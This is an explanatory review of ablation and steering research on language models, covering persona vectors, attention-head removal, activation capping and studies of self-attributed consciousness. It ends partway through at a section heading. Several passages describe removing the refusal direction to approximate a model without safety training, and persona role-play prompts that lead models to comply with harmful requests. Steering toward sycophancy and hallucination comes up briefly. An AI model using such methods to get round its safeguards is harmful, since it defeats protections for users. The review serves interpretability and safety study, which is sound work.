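# Ablating parts of steering and persona directions to test which model properties depend on them

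## How ablation is used to separate one model property from another

Ablation means removing part of a system to learn what that part contributes. In research on large language models, the part is usually a piece of the model's internal computation. Researchers run the model with and without the piece and compare the results. If the model stops flattering users when the piece is removed but still solves as many arithmetic problems as before, then the flattery depended on that piece and, as far as this test shows, the arithmetic did not.

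Many of these experiments concern personas, the characters and traits that a model displays in its answers. Researchers can push a model towards a persona by changing its internal state, which tends to change the tone of its answers, its description of itself, its choices in a task and its test scores all at once. They cannot tell from the outputs alone whether these changes have one source inside the model or several, but they can sometimes find out by removing parts of the push and seeing which changes disappear with each part.

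### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors it computes between input and output are its activations. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, a single running vector at each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's embedding, which is the vector that first represents the token in the model, and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer includes attention heads, small units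 that run in parallel. They move information from one token's vector to another's, and each head adds its own output to the stream.

This additive design makes intervention easy. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so a change at one layer reaches all the layers after it. The design also gives no single entry of the vector a special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and rotating the model's weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than individual entries. A direction u is a vector of length one, and the dot product x·u measures how far an activation x extends along it.

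The usual way to find a direction for a trait is to take a difference in means. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives a clear recipe, with altruism as the trait and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, as the subject. The researchers collected pairs of responses, one meant to show altruism and one meant not to. A second model rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the positive response scored at least 50 and the negative one less. They then ran each response through Qwen, averaged the activations over its tokens, and computed at each layer

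d = (1/n) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ),

where Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activations for the positive and the negative response of pair i, and n is the number of pairs. Dividing d by its own length gives the direction u. They worked mainly with layer 20, where the effects were stable.

Details vary between studies. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, call the difference in means the de facto standard for this purpose, but they mostly read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers.

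Once researchers have a direction, they can add it to the model's activations while it generates text. The added vector is called a steering vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes steering two open models with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The models talked about unethical acts when steered with the evil vector, flattered the user insincerely with the sycophancy vector, and made up facts with the hallucination vector. This shows that the vectors cause these behaviours.

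Averaging over many pairs cancels the differences that vary from pair to pair, such as topic, but keeps every systematic difference, including unwanted ones. If altruistic responses also tend to be longer and more polite, the altruism direction will contain some length and some politeness. Steering adds all of these together, so a successful steering experiment cannot separate their effects, which is the problem ablation addresses.

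### The removal formula

To remove a direction u from a vector x, one measures the extent of x along u and subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (x·u)u.

Since u has length one, x′·u = x·u − x·u = 0. The removal leaves nothing along u and doesn't change anything at right angles to it. Repeating the removal has no further effect. Steering against a trait, by contrast, subtracts a fixed amount of u regardless of how much the vector contains, so it can leave some of the component in place or overshoot and reverse its direction.

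Often the researcher wants to remove several directions at once, say a whole family of related traits. The formula becomes

x′ = x − Σᵢ (x·qᵢ)qᵢ,

where the qᵢ form an orthonormal basis of the space that the directions span: each has length one, and any two are at right angles. Using the original directions in place of such a basis would be a mistake wherever they overlap, because the formula would subtract the shared part more than once. Take x = (1, 0) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Together they span the entire plane, so a correct removal must leave nothing. Subtracting the two components separately leaves (−0.36, −0.48).

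### What the experimenter removes it from

The formula does not specify which vector x is, and the choice changes what the ablation tests. Kocielnik and colleagues apply it with the same basis in two places.

In removal from the steering vector, x is the steering vector. The researcher removes its component along u before adding the vector to the model's activations, and changes nothing else in the model. This tests whether the vector's effect depends on that component. If an altruism vector works just as well without its politeness component, its effect did not depend on that component.

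In removal from the activations, x is the model's own running state, and the researcher subtracts its component along u at every layer and every token while the model runs. This tests whether the computation depends on u at all, and the result can differ from that of removing the component from the steering vector. For example, a steering vector could have no component along u but cause a later layer to produce one, on which the outcome depends. Removing the component from the vector would then change nothing, while removing it from the activations would abolish the effect.

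Removing a direction from the activations alters the model even when nobody is steering it. For example, a direction that carries numerical quantity may be part of how the model produces any numerical answer. If it is removed, a questionnaire with a five-point scale may stop working for reasons unrelated to personality. Kocielnik and colleagues consider such removals harder to interpret for this reason.

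Other experiments remove one or more attention heads instead of a direction. They test whether an outcome depends on what those heads add to the residual stream, in any direction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 set the output of each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, to zero and found that most of them contributed little.

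Instead of setting the output to zero, one can replace it with its average over a set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both, while averaging removes only the varying part. Averaging is also less likely to put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation. But it can fail to distinguish clearly between sets of heads. In *Thinking Sparks!*, averaging out a set linked to reasoning and averaging out a comparison set both lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, list two further variants, adding random noise and substituting the activations from a different input. In their analysis, all of these fit one simple causal model with an input, a switch that is on or off, and an output that depends on both.

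### Outcomes and retention

An ablation can separate two properties only if the researcher measures both. The experiments in this field measure four kinds of outcome.

Capability benchmarks are sets of problems with known answers, such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects). Stylistic markers are features of the text that can be counted or rated, such as sentence length, slang or exclamation marks. Self-report is the model's description of itself, in free text or in a questionnaire. Task behaviour is how the model acts when a task requires a decision. Kocielnik and colleagues compared self-report with task behaviour. They measured self-report with two questionnaires designed for people, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks, and behaviour with two games in which the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon and must choose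 when to stop.

An ablation experiment needs to measure more than one outcome. Anthropic trained models on data that gave them undesirable traits, then steered against the corresponding persona vectors. Steering reduced the traits, but it could also lower the models' MMLU scores, which measuring the traits alone would not have revealed.

The standard summary for steering experiments is retention, the effect after removal divided by the effect before it. If a vector raises a questionnaire score by 10 points, but by only 3 after the researcher removes a direction from it, retention is 30%. Retention can exceed 100% if the removed component had been reducing the effect, and it is negative if the effect changes sign.

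Retention is a ratio, so it is unreliable when the original effect is small. An effect that falls from 0.2 points to 0.1 has a retention of 50%, which may be noise. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compute pooled retention only from cases where the vector clearly outperformed random directions before any removal. Experiments on heads usually involve no steering vector, so researchers just report how far each score drops.

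### Dissociation, necessity and sufficiency

The terms for interpreting such results come from the study of brain damage. Bell and Bultitude (2018) give the classical definitions in *Methods matter*. When a lesion impairs function A but spares function B, the result is called a dissociation. If a lesion elsewhere impairs B but spares A, the two results together are called a double dissociation. In language models, the ablation corresponds to the lesion and the outcome to the function.

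*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as most important for GSM8K. Setting these heads to zero lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 and an arithmetic score by 60.2, but lowered a third score, labelled "GEN", by only 1.0. Averaging instead of zeroing produced similar drops of 36.3, 55.4 and 1.0.

The second half of a double dissociation matters because mathematics may just be more fragile. A long calculation fails if any one step fails, so almost any kind of damage might show up there first. Removing five randomly chosen heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6, which is evidence against the idea that any damage will do. But removing some other, equally important set of heads might also have harmed mathematics most. Finding heads whose removal lowers the GEN score and spares mathematics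 would address this concern, because the greater fragility of mathematics could not explain that result. Even then, the inference has its critics. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes the classical view that it rests on an assumption of modularity, roughly that the system consists of parts that work independently.

A component is necessary for an outcome if the outcome fails without it, and sufficient if adding the component alone produces the outcome. Broadly, ablation tests necessity and steering tests sufficiency. Both properties are relative to the rest of the model, which must be working for either result to appear.

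Ablation can easily make a component seem more necessary than it is. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses an old warning by the neuroscientist Grobstein that damage to one part of a nervous system can alter a distant part, so that circuits still capable of producing a behaviour no longer produce it. Similarly, zeroing a head in a transformer gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and the failure may occur in those layers. *Thinking Sparks!* accordingly treats a large drop as evidence of necessity only "under complete removal". Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is. If a model has two routes to the same outcome, removing either one may change nothing, which could be misread as evidence that neither matters.

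### An example in three coordinates

As a made-up example, suppose the steering vector v = (3, 2, 1) changes the model's style in proportion to its first coordinate and the model's self-report in proportion to its second. The third coordinate affects neither.

Removing u = (0, 1, 0) from the steering vector v = (3, 2, 1) subtracts its component along u, v·u = 2, and leaves (3, 0, 1). The effect on self-report disappears and the effect on style is unchanged, so this is a dissociation. Removing (1, 0, 0) instead eliminates the effect on style and preserves the effect on self-report, which completes a double dissociation. Steering with (0, 2, 0) alone shifts self-report as much as the full vector did and leaves style unchanged, which shows that this component is sufficient for the effect on self-report.

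Now suppose the researcher does not know the true coordinates and has fitted the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), believing it represents self-report. This direction does lean toward self-report. The component of v along u is v·u = 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, and subtracting 3.4u = (2.04, 2.72, 0) from v leaves (0.96, −0.72, 1).

| Direction removed | Vector that remains | Style retained | Self-report retained |
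|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 2, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1) | 0% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.96, −0.72, 1) | 32% | −36% |

Removing u cuts the effect on style by two thirds and reverses the effect on self-report. Style and self-report are entirely separate in this model, so these changes do not show that they share a mechanism. The reversal follows from the geometry of the removal rather than from a hidden opposing force. The remaining vector must be at right angles to u, so 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second must equal zero. If the style component is still positive, the self-report component has to be negative.

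Removing a direction that overlaps both outcomes cannot separate them. The problem is worse in a real model than in the example, because the true coordinates are unknown and the outcomes may not respond proportionally.

### From brain lesions to amnesic probing

Experimenters were removing brain tissue from animals in the 1820s. Later that century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke studied patients with brain damage. In the standard double dissociation, which involves brain areas named after them, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who had severe difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers inferred from this case that the hippocampus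 is crucial to acquiring memories.

Bell and Bultitude list the limits of evidence from brain lesions. Nobody chooses where a stroke falls, patients often have other illnesses, and the brain may have reorganised itself by the time of testing. Language models are much easier to study this way, because the researcher decides exactly what to remove, tests the same model before and after, and can undo the damage. Bell and Bultitude also warn that different ways of disabling the same part can give different answers, and this applies to language models too. Patients with permanent lesions to the frontal eye fields are worse at suppressing eye movements, but temporarily inactivating the same area with magnetic stimulation made people better at it.

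*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) moved from removing parts of a model to removing information. At the time, many researchers studied language models by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues proposed deleting the information and checking whether the model's predictions got worse.

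To delete the property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and projected the activations so that this classifier no longer worked. They repeated this with a new classifier trained on what was left, until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. Removing information about where a phrase starts did not lower accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%, although a probe could read that property from the activations with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties studied, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing it affected word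 prediction. The damage also varied by type of word. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and their results cast doubt on the size of these effects. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the target information in two of the three cases. The method needed hundreds of projections (779 for syntactic dependencies), and removing that much severely damages the representation regardless of what the directions mean.

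They then tried a difference-in-means method, which uses one direction per class, calculated as the mean activation for that class minus the mean for all the others. Removing dependency information this way took 41 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 79.49%, while removing 41 random directions lowered it only to 93.98%. So BERT appears to use dependency information when it predicts words, but far less than the original drop to 7.05% suggested. LEACE, a removal method with stronger mathematical guarantees, gave similar results, with a smaller drop.

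Elazar and colleagues cautioned that their procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and that it may also remove features that merely correlate with the property. They also found that when they removed part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers could still recover most of it, losing only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. After removal in the second half of the network, accuracy fell by between 17 and 46 points. An ablation at a single early layer may therefore understate how much a model depends on a property. Removal at every layer became common after work in 2024 on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline certain requests.

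## Persona style and general capability: removing attention heads

A persona affects almost everything a model writes, so the parts of the model that produce it might also be needed for knowing facts and following instructions. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing attention heads from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used six personas, of which three are harmful (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three are character traits (humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects every effort to fail).

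### Finding the heads

For each persona, Izawa and colleagues used five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asked for the persona and the other for its absence. They used 20 questions per prompt and computed a difference in means from the resulting 200 responses. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through the MLP, a block that processes each token's vector separately. The researchers fitted a persona vector this way at the input and output of both, which is more places than usual.

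They then compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In Qwen, the persona vector in the residual stream turns gradually through the early layers, changes direction sharply after the attention heads in layer 20 add their output, and keeps its new direction through the remaining layers. In Llama, the sharp turn comes at layer 14. Such a turn might only mark a general stage of processing, so the researchers repeated the analysis with activations from answers to 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no comparable turn, but Qwen showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so the evidence for Qwen is less clear. The same layers stood out in steering tests, where adding the persona vector to a layer's attention output raised the trait substantially at layer 20 in Qwen (layer 19 for hallucination)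 and layer 14 in Llama. Adding it to MLP outputs did very little.

Since each head adds its own output to the stream, the persona vector a of a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' persona vectors cᵢ. The contribution score of head i is

sᵢ = cᵢ·a.

The scores of all the heads in a layer add up to a·a, the squared length of the layer's vector, so each score is one head's share of that total. A head that pushes against the persona gets a negative score. Heads 3, 5 and 28 stood out in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Because vector length affects the size of a dot product, they also ranked the heads by cosine similarity, and the same heads ranked highest.

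### Zeroing the heads in sequence

Izawa and colleagues ablated attention heads in Qwen with the persona prompts switched on. They set the high-scoring heads of layer 20 to zero, then those of layer 15, then those of layer 19, keeping the earlier ones at zero. Steering at these three layers had clearly raised the traits. They then also zeroed heads from two comparison layers, 24 and 18, where steering had had little effect.

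The evaluation used four scores. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherency, meaning whether the text was clear and made sense. MMLU measured knowledge, and IFEval measured whether the model followed instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

The researchers plot the results without printing the values, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the effects. The trait score fell steeply over the first three steps and hardly changed when they then zeroed the heads of layers 24 and 18. Coherency and MMLU stayed stable, as did IFEval at first. In the main text, the researchers claim only that IFEval does not drop when they zero the heads of layer 20, but in the caption to the curves they extend this to layer 15. This implies that instruction following starts to fall at the third step, when they zero the heads of layer 19. In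 Llama, they report no loss of coherency, MMLU or IFEval.

Layers 24 and 18 are a weak comparison because they were ablated last, when the trait score was already low and had little room to fall. This sequence therefore can't show what removing their heads alone would have done. In a more useful control, reported in the appendix, Izawa and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen heads in Qwen, and the trait score barely changed. This is good evidence that arbitrary damage to the model isn't enough to remove the persona.

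But removing random heads did not lower coherency, MMLU or IFEval either. Qwen can evidently lose a few arbitrary heads without losing MMLU points, so the stability of MMLU after removing the style heads is not specific to those heads. The comparison makes the drop in IFEval more informative, because removing random heads did not cause one, while removing the high-scoring heads apparently did once the set included layer 19.

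The trait score may also have dropped because the removed heads merely carry the system prompt's instruction to the answer. That prompt told the model to be humorous or cruel, and a model that ignores the instruction will score low on the trait. Steering the heads under a neutral prompt also brought out the persona, but either explanation would lead us to expect that.

Zeroing a head also removes output that does not depend on the persona. Suppose a head adds 5 units along some direction on ordinary text and 7 under the humorous prompt. Zeroing removes all 7 units, while replacing the head's output with its average over ordinary text would remove only the 2 that depend on the persona. If the trait score also fell under averaging, the loss of the other 5 units could not be the reason. If IFEval fell under zeroing but not under averaging, the drop at layer 19 would probably reflect the loss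 of this constant output rather than any role in following instructions. Averaging over humorous answers instead would put the humour back in. Izawa and colleagues used only zeroing.

### Are the circuits "orthogonal"?

From the ablation, the researchers conclude that these heads are "orthogonal to the circuits responsible for factual knowledge, or instruction following". They measured no angle between persona vectors and anything related to knowledge, so they have not shown orthogonality in the geometric sense. If the word just means independent, the evidence is a single dissociation between the trait score and MMLU, and they did not test for the reverse dissociation. For instruction following, even the single dissociation seems to fail at the third step.

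MMLU is also a coarse measure for this purpose, as the same researchers show. When they steered the residual stream, MMLU fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the generated text had already become incoherent. Multiple-choice questions need only a letter as an answer, so the score reflects little of a collapse in writing. A stable MMLU score therefore supports little more than the claim that multiple-choice knowledge survived, and only if the test has enough questions to detect a loss.

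The steering results in *Steering at the Source* suggest some overlap between persona style and general capability. Izawa and colleagues compared five places to steer, computing the average trait score each could reach while keeping coherency at 80 or above. They made 12 comparisons per model, with six personas amplified and six suppressed. Steering only the three heads did best in 11 comparisons in Qwen and 9 in Llama. For amplifying humour in Qwen, it reached a score of 60.7, against 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. This is a much better trade-off, but it falls well short of "perfectly preserving" clear and logical writing, as the paper's lay summary claims.

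All four exceptions were attempts to amplify a harmful persona: evil in Qwen, and evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Llama. With harmful personas, steering the residual stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. The researchers infer that harmful responses come from circuits that "partially overlap" with factual reasoning and instruction following. This is hard to reconcile with orthogonality, but it might be expected because, unlike joking, fabricating facts or agreeing with a mistaken user requires a model to depart from its factual knowledge.

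The pattern of three heads in one layer did not hold in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, where Izawa and colleagues found effective heads spread over several layers and no single sharp turn in the persona vector.

*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) also claims that personality and reasoning are orthogonal, but on much less evidence. It describes them as occupying distinct subspaces of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and claims negligible losses on intelligence benchmarks but reports no benchmark scores. Wang's training objective pushes the directions for the five personality traits towards right angles with one another, but Wang does not measure their angle to anything involved in reasoning.

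### Counting style and judging it

Izawa and colleagues named the heads after style but measured style only through the judge's trait scores. A program can count many features of style directly, such as exclamation marks per hundred words, the share of words in capitals, line breaks, bullet points, and how often an answer uses words from a fixed list of slang. These counts are exact and repeatable, but researchers have to adjust them for length because longer answers tend to contain more of each feature. Counting punctuation also can't distinguish sarcasm from sincerity. A judge model can try, but researchers can't tell from its score which features of the text affected it.

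Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, which ranged from capital letters, em dashes and double spacing to personality traits and impressions of public figures. They had GPT-4.1 score all of them against written rubrics, even the simple formats that would have been easy to count. This puts every behaviour on one scale from 0 to 100, but it is less precise than counting for the simple formats. Bas and Novak also found that the trait score rises with steering strength and then declines as the answers become incoherent. A low trait score can therefore mean that the persona is absent or that the text is incoherent. Coherency stayed stable in the head ablation, which is evidence against the second explanation.

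A judge may also reward style itself. Style is part of the definition of some personas. The rubric for "passionate" includes "vivid, enthusiastic language", and exclamation points are allowed in one of that persona's prompts but forbidden in its neutral counterpart. A lower score after an ablation could mean that the model has become less enthusiastic or only that its punctuation has changed. The rubric for "evil" is about intent to harm, so style should matter less there.

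One sample answer in Izawa and colleagues' paper suggests that this is a real problem. Under strong steering towards humour, Qwen answered a question about recycling with text that soon broke down into repetitions of the word "like". The judge gave it 0.3 for coherency but 55.9 for humour. The text contained hardly any jokes, so the judge was presumably responding to the chatty tone.

Izawa and colleagues checked the judge against people. Three annotators picked the stronger of two responses and agreed with the judge in 92.8% of cases for traits and 91.7% for coherency. But each pair had one response scoring above 80 and one scoring between 10 and 30, so the differences were large, and exclamation marks may sway people too. A better test would add capitals and exclamation marks to neutral answers without changing their content, then measure whether the trait score rises.

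The coherency score has a similar problem. Incoherent responses often contained words in capitals and few line breaks, so coherency was hard to separate from format. The rubric also gives its top score only to answers with no hallucinations, so for the hallucination persona, the trait and coherency scores partly measure the same thing.

### When adding a direction works and removing it does not

The head ablation lowered the traits it targeted, but *The Steerable Self* (2026) reports a case where ablation failed. The study compares ways of changing the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in small Llama models. Adding a difference-in-means direction to the activations shifted the traits both up and down, and raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Removing directions from the activations did not reliably shift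 the traits, even though the two methods had the same peak layers.

The directions were sufficient to change the traits, but the ablation gave no evidence that they were necessary. This can happen when a model's ordinary activations are already close to zero along a direction. Suppose activations extend 4 units along the extraversion direction when a model writes extraverted answers, −4 when it writes introverted ones and 0.5 in its ordinary answers. Adding 6 units takes an ordinary answer to 6.5, well past the extraverted average. Removing the direction takes it from 0.5 to 0, which a judge is unlikely to notice. The study was comparing ways to raise and lower traits, and removal is poorly suited to this because it can only move an activation towards zero along the direction.

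Removing attention heads may not reduce extraversion, even in a model that shows the trait strongly, if the model can produce extraverted text another way or if later layers compensate for the missing heads.

Izawa and colleagues switched the persona on before the ablation, so there was something to remove, and they zeroed whole attention heads rather than a single direction. Their result is therefore compatible with the Big Five result. If a model shows little of a trait to begin with, the fact that removing a direction changes nothing is weak evidence that the trait does not depend on that direction.

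### Holding activations within a range

Researchers can also limit how far activations move along a direction without removing it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with a direction for the helpful assistant that chat models play by default. They prompted three models to play 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards, and averaged the activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation for a model's default behaviour minus the mean over the characters it fully played.

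Steering away from the assistant end of the axis made the models more likely to claim a human life story or an invented name, and steering further made their writing mystical and theatrical. The axis therefore affects both self-description and style. Even without steering, the models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In a separate test, the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often when they had just been playing a character far from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

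To hold the models in place, Lu and colleagues used what they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the unit vector along the axis, and τ is a threshold. If h extends 7 units along v and τ is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h extends 3 units, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2v to bring it up to 5. The cap therefore sets a lower limit on how far h extends along v, despite its name. Ablation would reduce both activations to 0 along v.

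They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with τ close to the ordinary assistant's typical value. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It did not reduce performance on IFEval, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K or EQ-Bench (a test of emotional intelligence), and some settings improved performance slightly.

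Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using these same prompts and benchmarks, so the chosen setting may look more harmless than it would on new tests. They also summed the changes across the four benchmarks when choosing, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. Benchmark questions are mostly bounded tasks, which keep a model near the assistant end of the axis anyway, so the cap has less to correct. The experiment is good evidence that capping can restrain harmful personas with little loss of measured capability. It doesn't show whether capability depends on the axis, because capping leaves the component in the activations. Testing that would require ablating the axis itself and running the same benchmarks before and after.

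## Claims to have a mind and the ability to reason about minds

Companies train chat models to deny being conscious, partly because claims of consciousness can feed users' delusions. In people, recognising one's own mental states is part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what oneself and others believe, want or intend. If the same is true of language models, training a model to deny having a mind could make it worse at understanding its users. Kim, Street and colleagues, based mainly at Google, tested this in March 2026 in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. They added experiments in July in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*.

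### Higher ratings of mind, similar theory-of-mind scores

Both studies used three small open chat models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B). Kim and colleagues removed the refusal-associated direction from the models' activations to approximate how they would behave without safety training.

They then gave the models a questionnaire designed for people, with questions such as how much free will a car has or how much a cheetah experiences emotions. Answers range from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). In five further questions, they asked each model whether it was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it had a soul.

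In July they also steered the otherwise unmodified models by adding what they call the consciousness vector at one layer. This vector is the mean activation for text in which a model affirms its own consciousness minus the mean for text in which it denies being conscious. The table shows the July averages over the three models alongside the averages of 500 US residents.

| Rated entity | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People's average |
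|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural entities | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

Removing the refusal direction roughly doubled the models' ratings of their own minds, and adding the consciousness vector more than tripled them. The title of the July paper claims that this restores human beliefs and values, but the questionnaire results support the claim only for animals. For chatbots, technology and natural entities such as mountains and the ocean, the unmodified models already matched people closely, and both interventions made the match worse.

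The claim has better support from 95 items of the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Both interventions brought the models' answers closer to those of American respondents, and steering did so more. But Kim and colleagues measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is very large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. A model can therefore improve its score by becoming less certain. If 60% of people answer yes, the divergence is 1.18 for a model that gives yes 99% probability and 0.02 for one that gives it 50%. The average improvement was 0.83 under steering and 0.31 under removal, and some of this may reflect less certain answers. Uncertainty cannot explain all of it, because on life after death, steering moved the average answer from −0.73 to +0.53 on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), close to the human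 average of +0.61.

Removing the refusal direction hardly changed theory-of-mind scores. In July, accuracy changed by −1.4 points on MoToMQA, a set of true-or-false statements about what characters in short stories think, including what they think about each other's thoughts. It changed by +0.2 points on HI-ToM, which uses stories about characters who move objects and tell each other where the objects are. Accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions did not change. In March, the changes for the same three models had been +2.4, −4.2 and +2.1 points.

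None of these changes was statistically significant, but that does not show that the scores were equal. Given the standard error that Kim and colleagues report, the HI-ToM result in March is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1. The MMLU result under steering is less informative than it looks, because they chose the strength of the consciousness vector to keep MMLU within 4 points of its original value. They did not use the theory-of-mind tests to choose the strength, so the stable scores on those tests are better evidence.

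Kim and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that suppressing claims of consciousness did make the models they studied at the start of the project worse at theory-of-mind tasks, but that this changed with newer releases. Any separation between these claims and theory-of-mind ability may therefore be specific to particular models.

The averages also hide large differences between the three models. Averaged over the five questions about itself, the rating rose from 1.6 to 7.6 in Gemma-2-2B, from 4.7 to 6.0 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.0 to 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-2B accounts for about three quarters of the total increase. Gemma-2-9B's rating of itself as an agent, which the questionnaire defines as having states like beliefs and desires that explain one's actions, rose from 0.05 to 3.37, but its rating of its own consciousness rose only from 0.00 to 0.15. In March, its consciousness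 rating had risen by 1.97 when it reasoned before answering and by 0.22 when it answered directly, so the result for this model depends heavily on the format.

### The half that is missing

Kim and colleagues call theory of mind and self-attribution dissociable, but they showed only half of a double dissociation. They did not look for a second ablation that lowers theory-of-mind scores without changing the ratings, so their result could mean only that ratings are easier to shift. A small change in the model's tone can move a rating from 2 to 4, whereas a true-or-false answer changes only if the model reaches the opposite conclusion.

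For the second ablation, they could have used a theory-of-mind direction they had already fitted for a separate analysis. This direction is the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers to MoToMQA questions. Removing it might lower theory-of-mind scores without changing the ratings. However, a direction fitted this way may represent correctness in general. MoToMQA's factual questions about the same stories would provide a check. If accuracy on these fell just as much, the ablation would not have been specific to theory of mind.

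Kim and colleagues compared directions in Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into a chat model. They fitted a safety direction pointing from compliance with harmful requests to refusal, and a mind-attribution direction pointing from denying that things have minds to affirming it. Averaged over layers, the angle between the two widened from 100° to 110°. The angle between the safety and consciousness directions widened from 94° to 100°, while the angle between safety and theory of mind stayed at 86°. After tuning, affirming a mind resembled complying with a harmful request somewhat more than before. They conclude that safety training "binds self-consciousness and mind attribution to its representation of harm".

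A placebo test gave good evidence that the shift did not come from the subjects of the questions, as it might have if tuning had taught the model to be wary of talking about robots. The placebo items kept the same subjects but asked about ordinary properties, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. The direction fitted to these items showed no significant shift.

The real items are also more doubtful than the placebo items. It is very doubtful that mountains have free will, whereas nobody disputes that cheetahs are fast. Tuning may therefore have trained the model to reject doubtful claims of every kind. There is some reason to suspect this broader effect, because removing the refusal direction also raised the models' belief in all 13 items of a questionnaire on the supernatural, including crystal healing and astrology, which do not obviously involve attributing a mind to anything.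 A stricter placebo would combine the same subjects with doubtful claims that do not involve minds, such as that a mountain can cure illness.

Kim and colleagues probably overstate the significance of the shifts as well. They treat the 32 layers as independent observations, but each layer adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers have much in common. A change in angle also does not show that the model's answers about minds depend on the safety direction.

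### Would a tendency to agree produce the same ratings?

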